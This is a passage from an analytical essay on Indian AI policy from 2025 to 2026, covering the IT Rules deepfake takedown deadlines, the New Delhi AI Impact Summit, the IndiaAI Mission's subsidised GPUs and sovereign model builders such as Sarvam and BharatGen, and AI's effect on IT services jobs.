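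The November episode prematurely treated the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, India's privacy law, as officially in force. The government had only just issued the detailed rules, and the Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Clear consent forms and protection for under-18s were still eighteen months away.

Mint's editorial pages took a similar line on the guidelines. *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) called them a pragmatic step and said their results would show whether India needed a dedicated AI law. *Can we police AI fakes in the age of whizzy tech?* (2026) opens with almost the same sentence about the absence of such a law, so one person may well have written both. Neither is signed, and attributing them to D'Monte would be a guess.

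### The 2026 rules and the two-hour deadline

The second of those articles was a response to a much firmer policy. In February 2026 the government amended its IT Rules, which set out what online platforms must do to keep their "safe harbour", or legal protection from liability for what users post. The amendments took effect on 20 February and cut three time limits:

| What the platform must do | Old limit | New limit |
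|---|---|---|
| Remove intimate images of a person, or fakes impersonating them, after that person complains | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Remove other unlawful content after a court or government order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Resolve an ordinary user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Mint describes the two-hour limit as covering non-consensual sexual imagery, including deepfakes. The rule also covers electronic impersonation, such as a doctored image of someone fully clothed, but the complaint has to come from the person shown or someone acting for them. A politician could use it against a faked confession, but a voter who spotted the fake would have to rely on the seven-day process.

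Platforms must also label AI-generated content clearly. Those with over 5 million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers. When the government proposed this in October 2025, Mint ran an article arguing that it "effectively collapses the distinction between a platform and a publisher". This goes too far, because a platform that labels a video hasn't selected it the way a publisher selects what to print. But the article was right that platforms would have to start inspecting content they had previously only hosted.

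Labelling rules will work best with people who mean no harm. A fraudster won't declare a video fake, and can make it with downloadable software that adds no hidden data. The platform then has to rely on detection tools, which miss some fakes and flag some genuine recordings.

D'Monte and Das discussed the amendments in an episode released on 16 February 2026, whose title is a question about how enforceable such short deadlines are. The episode notes on Play Podcasts describe the removal times as the strictest in the world. The hosts talked about how hard the two-hour limit would be to meet in practice, and asked whether seven days for handling complaints was enough to make platforms accountable. The notes don't specify which host held which view.

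The government argues for speed because a fake can go viral long before a 36-hour deadline runs out. This argument is very persuasive for intimate images, since most of the harm comes from people seeing them, and removing them the next day doesn't undo that. Large platforms can also automate much of this work. Once they have identified an image, they can compute a digital fingerprint of it and block further copies.

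The first decision is the difficult one. Suppose a complaint about a video of a couple arrives at three in the morning, in Tamil. A moderator has two hours to work out whether the complainant is the person shown and whether that person agreed to the posting. Most companies will remove the video before examining the complaint properly, because a platform risks its safe harbour if it wrongly leaves the video up but only an annoyed user if it wrongly takes it down.

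For intimate images that is probably acceptable, since a lawful video that disappears for a few days does little damage. The three-hour limit is harder to defend because it applies to government orders about many kinds of unlawful content, including political speech, and leaves platforms almost no time to question an order that is itself unlawful. The podcast episode's title concerns whether platforms can meet short deadlines, but what they will delete to meet them is at least as important.

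Mint's unsigned article presents the amendments as the end of a period of "calibrated restraint", but it leaves out MeitY's demand in March 2024 for a say over which models could be released. The government retreated from that severe demand within a fortnight, then spent two years turning the part about deepfakes into law. The 2026 rules are stricter than the 2025 guidelines, but they govern what platforms do with AI content and don't require permission to release a model.

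### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four days before the new rules took effect, India opened the fourth in the series of summits that had begun at Bletchley. The summits' names reflect a shift in the agenda from whether AI might cause a catastrophe to who would benefit from it. Britain held an AI *Safety* Summit in 2023. After a meeting in Seoul in 2024, France held an AI *Action* Summit in 2025, and India's was the AI *Impact* Summit.

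Mint's newsletter covered the event under the headline "India AI Summit: Ops need to match Optics". The opening, which TelecomLive reposted as *India AI Summit*, has no byline, so D'Monte or another of the newsletter's writers may have written the piece.

The writer credits India with a large ambition to speak on AI for the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. India would do this by promoting open-source models and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as its digital identity and payment networks. The criticism is mostly in the headline and the tone. The organisers had extended the summit to a sixth day, but the writer points out that exhibitors would be packing up by Saturday afternoon and that world leaders had booked their flights long before.

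This is fair as a comment on diplomacy, since an extra day without the leaders won't produce an agreement. It is a little hard on the exhibition, though. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* also reports confusion in the early days, but puts attendance at more than 500,000 visits. With crowds that large, it was reasonable to offer the public another day.

Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, cared more about the summit's results than about how well it ran. At a preparatory meeting, it wanted participants to turn their conversations into "deliverables" that the summit's working groups could use, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. It stressed practical uses of AI from India and the Global South, adapted to local conditions. The advice to India's AI builders in a later Carnegie India podcast was similar: start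 at the grassroots, keep things simple and put people at the centre.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) collects perspectives on the summit under a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so there is no single Carnegie verdict to compare with the newsletter's. But like the newsletter's writer, who wanted the event to run as well as it looked, the contributors to Carnegie's dialogue were concerned with delivery. They wanted the summit to lead to something people could use.

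India's bid to lead the Global South also met a more basic disagreement over how much countries should rely on foreign AI. Shaastra describes a worry among formerly colonised countries that they will become dependent again unless AI is trained on their own languages and data. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, replied that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that real "sovereign AI" meant owning and using the best technology available, which Shaastra notes would be made in the United States.

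## India's own AI models, computing power and IT jobs, 2024 to 2026

The Indian government had been committed to home-grown AI for almost two years when Kratsios called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. D'Monte's main piece on that effort is a feature he wrote with Das in June 2025. Colleagues and outside columnists wrote most of Mint's other signed articles on Indian models and IT services jobs.

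### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so that is about ₹104 billion, or $1.2 billion. The Mission has seven parts, whose progress the government set out in the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025):

| Part | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, at ₹65 an hour |
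| Applications | 30 approved, in fields such as farming and health |
| AIKosh, a data platform | Over 5,500 datasets and 251 models |
| Foundation models | 12 developers chosen from over 500 proposals |
| Skills | Support for 13,500 students and researchers, and new training labs in smaller cities |
| Start-up finance | A programme to help 10 start-ups expand into Europe |
| Safe and trusted AI | 13 projects, on subjects such as bias and privacy |

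Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look. AIKosh had 26,000 downloads, fewer than five for each dataset or model on it.

The computing part has grown fastest. Private companies supply the GPUs and the government subsidises their use. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and the pool reached 34,333 in mid-2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. In February 2026 the government planned to add another 20,000, according to *India unveiled three Sovereign AI models at the AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the exam-coaching firm Vision IAS.

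A developer who runs 1,000 GPUs day and night for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. At the subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour, that costs ₹4.68 crore, or roughly $540,000. The best official guide to the market price comes from Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, who in January 2025 put the going rate abroad at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that rate, the same computing would cost between $1.8 million and $2.16 million, or about ₹15.5 crore to ₹18.6 crore at the exchange rate of the time. The developer therefore pays between a quarter and a third of the market price. The actual saving depends on the chip, because ₹65 is a single rate for a pool that includes several kinds.

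In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau boasted that India's pool, then 18,693 GPUs, was nearly nine times as large as the one used for DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had sent American technology shares down that January. The comparison flatters India, because DeepSeek's pool of about 2,000 GPUs was used to train one model, while many developers and researchers have to share India's.

But DeepSeek did change the argument about cost. Mint's *DeepSeek's lean AI and India's AI future* (2025), an unsigned explainer, described it as a sign that India could build effective models without the most expensive chips or gigantic data centres. It compared DeepSeek's training cost of under $6 million with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI was due to spend in a year on training and operating ChatGPT. Those figures measure different things, since the first covers one successful training run and the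 second includes serving a huge number of users.

Still, the conclusion was largely right. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly ₹18 crore at India's subsidised rate, less than 0.2% of the Mission's budget. India can afford many runs of that size, but it has few people who have already made the expensive mistakes that come before a successful one.

### The case for sovereign models

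D'Monte and Das (2025) write in *Why Sovereign LLMs Are India's Big AI Test* that the best-known models learned from collections dominated by English, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the web archive Common Crawl, and that these models all "falter" when faced with India's linguistic diversity. A model prompted in an Indian language may hallucinate, mistranslate an important phrase or miss the cultural context.

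The reasons are mostly statistical. Suppose a farmer asks in Telugu whether a crop-insurance scheme covers hail. A model trained on little Telugu text has had few examples of how farmers describe hail damage, or of the official Telugu terms for the scheme. It may instead translate from English news reports about the scheme and use a word that means something else to the insurer. Many Indians also mix English with another language in one sentence, or type Hindi in Roman letters, and encyclopedia articles contain little of either.

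Cost is a further problem. The software that splits text into fragments for a model learns those fragments from the training data. If that data is mostly English, a common English word may be one fragment while a Telugu word is split into several. A Telugu speaker then gets a slower and more expensive answer to the same question.

D'Monte and Das also warn that the digital divide will widen if AI can't understand Indian internet users who don't use English. They expect India to have more than 500 million such users by 2030. The country has over 1.4 billion people, 22 official languages and thousands of dialects.

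The warning is persuasive, but "all falter" is too sweeping. Foreign models were already much better in Hindi, which has plenty of online text, than in smaller languages. More importantly, Indians' need for models that work in their languages doesn't mean Indians have to build them. A Google model that worked very well in Odia would narrow the divide just as well. D'Monte and Das define sovereign models much more strictly, as systems built, trained and deployed entirely within India on Indian data, so the case for them needs an argument about control.

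They are more cautious about who will use the models. Their subtitle says uses abound in public services but businesses are "on a wait and watch mode". Public services have a clear use for the models because a government department has to serve people whatever language they speak, often by phone, and the alternative may be a long queue or no help at all. Indian authorities were already using such tools when the article came out. That month, Bhashini, the government's translation platform, agreed to provide multilingual AI for the railways.

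A company can be choosier. If its customers use English, it can rent a foreign model now and change supplier later, but otherwise it still has to ask whether a new Indian model will be accurate, cheap and available in three years. The government had chosen only four developers by June 2025, so a company lost very little by waiting.

One of the four was Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up and the first to get the subsidised chips. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Mint that it was "not just a model builder" and wanted to sell applications too, which looks like a sensible response to hesitant customers. Das (2025) has the only byline on that interview, *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, and signed interviews by D'Monte with Indian model builders are hard to find.

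### From scratch, or on top of Gemma?

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers, chooses all the data, and pays for the months of computing that turn those numbers into a model that can write. A developer can instead download a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a much smaller set of examples, such as translations between Hindi and Tamil. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but the developer inherits whatever the original company put into the model.

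Sarvam AI's *India's Sovereign Large Language Model*, which announced the company's selection, promised foundation models built "from scratch". Yet three of the four developers chosen by mid-2025 (Sarvam, Soket AI and Gnani) were also fine-tuning Gemma, Google's downloadable model. Shadma Shaikh, not D'Monte, wrote about this apparent contradiction in Mint that August. Shaikh (2025), in *Why India Wants Sovereign AI Assets*, defends the start-ups, arguing that India has too little good training data and too urgent a market to build everything in isolation.

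Others thought the government should drop the larger ambition. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, was the best-known sceptic. Inc42's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* gives good reason for doubt, citing a projection by the research group Epoch AI that training a single frontier model could cost over $1 billion by 2027, which is most of what India has budgeted for the whole Mission. In the Mint article *Let's forge our own path amid a foundational tug of war*, Swaroop (2025) argued that India would do better to focus on specific applications than to try to catch up.

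Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* argued, in reply to Nilekani, that useful models depend more on innovation than on endless resources. Srinivas of Perplexity went further in Mint's DeepSeek explainer, where he wanted India to build the "muscle" to train models that could compete globally on every benchmark, not only in Indian languages.

The other main argument for building a model from scratch is control. Ganesh Ramakrishnan directs BharatGen, a government-funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. He told Shaastra that India "can and must control" a model's data, architecture, training and values, because models trained mainly on Western text reflect Western assumptions about matters such as individual agency. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers, but nobody outside Google can inspect all of Gemma's training data.

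Two events made the fear of dependence much more concrete. In July 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Nayara, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, which set off a debate in India, as Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) reports.

In both events an American company stopped providing a service, which strengthens the case for a model that runs on Indian computers but doesn't show that India has to train it from scratch. A copy of Gemma on a server in Mumbai would keep working after such a cutoff, though India might never get the next version. A model trained entirely in Bengaluru would still depend on imported chips. Srinivas's argument about skill is therefore more convincing than the argument about supply. People who have trained a model from scratch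 can do it again when a foreign company stops sharing its models.

It is unclear which side D'Monte takes. The definition he and Das give would exclude anything built on Gemma, but they were describing the government's goal.

### Small language models

Some participants in the 2026 debate wanted India to concentrate on small language models, which need much less memory. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers it learns in training, and each usually takes up two bytes. A model with 105 billion parameters therefore needs about 210 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of two of the best-known data-centre GPUs. A model with 2 billion needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, so a rural clinic could run it despite a poor internet connection.

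Many tasks also don't need a large model. ThePrint quotes investor Rob May, who compares using a 400-billion-parameter model to sort simple requests with delivering a pizza by Boeing 747. Some Indian companies had reached a similar view by early 2025. *Shrinking AI* (Verma and Ghosh, 2025), published in Mint, reports that two education companies, a fitness start-up and a cloud firm were developing smaller tools for their own users.

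The main drawback of small models is that they contain less knowledge and perform poorly outside their specialism. They may also do little to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI, because developers often train them on the answers of large models, which may themselves be foreign. Shaastra calls this "teacher-to-student" method common across big technology companies.

D'Monte and Das say only that small models are typically built for specific uses and that the Mission funds them alongside large ones. D'Monte does not appear to have argued for small models in a signed piece.

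### The twelve developers and their models

The government had chosen twelve developers by the end of 2025. Besides Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and BharatGen, it chose Gan AI, Avaatar AI, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab. The Press Information Bureau calls them all start-ups, though Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest IT companies.

The money is spread unevenly. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) puts BharatGen's share at ₹989 crore, almost a tenth of the Mission's budget. Sarvam trained on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to complete DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours in about four weeks.

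Several developers launched models around the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Sarvam's largest has 105 billion parameters. BharatGen released Param2, a multilingual model with 17 billion, and Gnani released Vachana, a text-to-speech model. Sarvam also offers a speech recogniser that covers all 22 official languages and can handle phone-quality audio and speakers who switch language mid-sentence, according to the Press Information Bureau. The recogniser may be more useful than the 105-billion-parameter model for the public services D'Monte and Das had in mind, because many of the people who most need help would rather talk than type.

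Sarvam later raised $350 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India's Intelligence Infrastructure?* on the venture-capital blog Junior VC. But Krutrim, which Mint's DeepSeek explainer had listed among the hopefuls, was not one of the twelve and has since faded.

There is much less evidence of use than of funding. Tech Mahindra told IT Brief Australia that its multilingual models handle 3.8 million queries a month from more than 10,000 active users. That is up to 380 queries per user a month, or about a dozen a day, which seems more typical of staff at work than of citizens asking about pensions. The company also reported 92% "conversational accuracy". If that means 8% of answers are wrong, the models give about 300,000 wrong answers a month.

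Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, set a far higher standard in Outlook Business' *If We're Not Ambitious, We'll Only Build Small Things*. He will count the company a success only when every Indian can get services through simple AI-powered interfaces, which no Indian developer is close to achieving.

D'Monte and Das ask in their article whether Indian models serve Indians better than foreign ones do. A parameter count and a valuation don't answer that question. A fair test would have native speakers put the same everyday questions to Sarvam's model and to Gemini, in mixed language and over a bad phone line, and grade the answers without knowing which model gave them. Foreign models are improving too, so Sarvam would have to win that test repeatedly.

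### IT services jobs

India's IT companies employ far more people than its model builders. D'Monte has discussed AI and layoffs on the podcast, but signed articles by him on jobs in Indian IT services are hard to find. There is no forecast of his to check, and the figures below come from other sources.

India's IT industry grew by charging Western clients for engineers' time. The stockbroker Zerodha's *Has AI Broken the Indian IT Model?* describes companies moving work that cost $150 an hour in New York to much cheaper engineers in Bengaluru, and growing by hiring more of them. AI undermines this model. If 80 engineers with AI tools can do the work of 100, a company that bills by the hour loses a fifth of its revenue on that contract. A company on a fixed-price contract keeps the saving until the client asks for a discount.

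In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest private employer, said it would lay off 12,000 people, about 2% of its staff. Pai (2025), in *The great AI shake-up*, an opinion column for Mint, saw this as the start of much larger job losses. He expected AI agents to take over testing, simple programming and infrastructure support, and cited forecasts that the IT industry, which employs over 5.6 million people, could lose up to half a million jobs within a few years.

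Pai's account of the work at risk is plausible, but the TCS layoffs are weak evidence for it. Testing and simple programming are junior jobs, whereas TCS was mostly cutting middle and senior managers. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and played down automation. Perhaps a company that expects to hire fewer juniors needs fewer managers, but a company with too many managers would also have made these cuts without AI. Another Mint columnist, Mehra (2025), argued in *The Indian IT services model has finally begun to falter* that layoffs were a poor measure of the industry's health because the industry was adapting.

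On revenue, Mehra has been right so far. Nasscom expected the technology industry to earn $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, up 6.1%, according to *When AI Writes Its Own Code* by Kotak Neo, another broker. But jobs no longer rise reliably with sales. In 2023-24, TCS, Infosys and Wipro all reduced their headcount for the first time in nearly two decades, The Quint reports. AI can explain only part of that, because the companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and the coding tools of 2023 were weak. The tools of 2026 are far better, so it will soon be harder to discount AI's role in any further cuts.

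The layoffs at Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India, show how hard it is to tell why jobs are being cut. In 2026 it planned to cut about 4,000 jobs, roughly 1% of its workforce. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Cognizant Layoffs Driven by AI Automation Impact Thousands in India* (2026), calls the layoffs "a direct consequence" of automation, but this explanation is labelled as AI-generated. Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand* also cites slowing demand and says Cognizant was still hiring strongly. A company that lays off some people while hiring others may be changing its mix of skills more than the size of its workforce.

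NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, is fairly hopeful about that change. The foreword to its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) contrasts the common fear of mass job losses with the argument that people who can use AI will replace those who can't, while new kinds of job appear. A 45-year-old tester replaced by a 23-year-old would benefit little from those new jobs unless retraining works. The Press Information Bureau reports that over 1.85 million people had signed up for the government's main technology retraining programme by August 2025. About 337,000, fewer than one in five, had finished a course.
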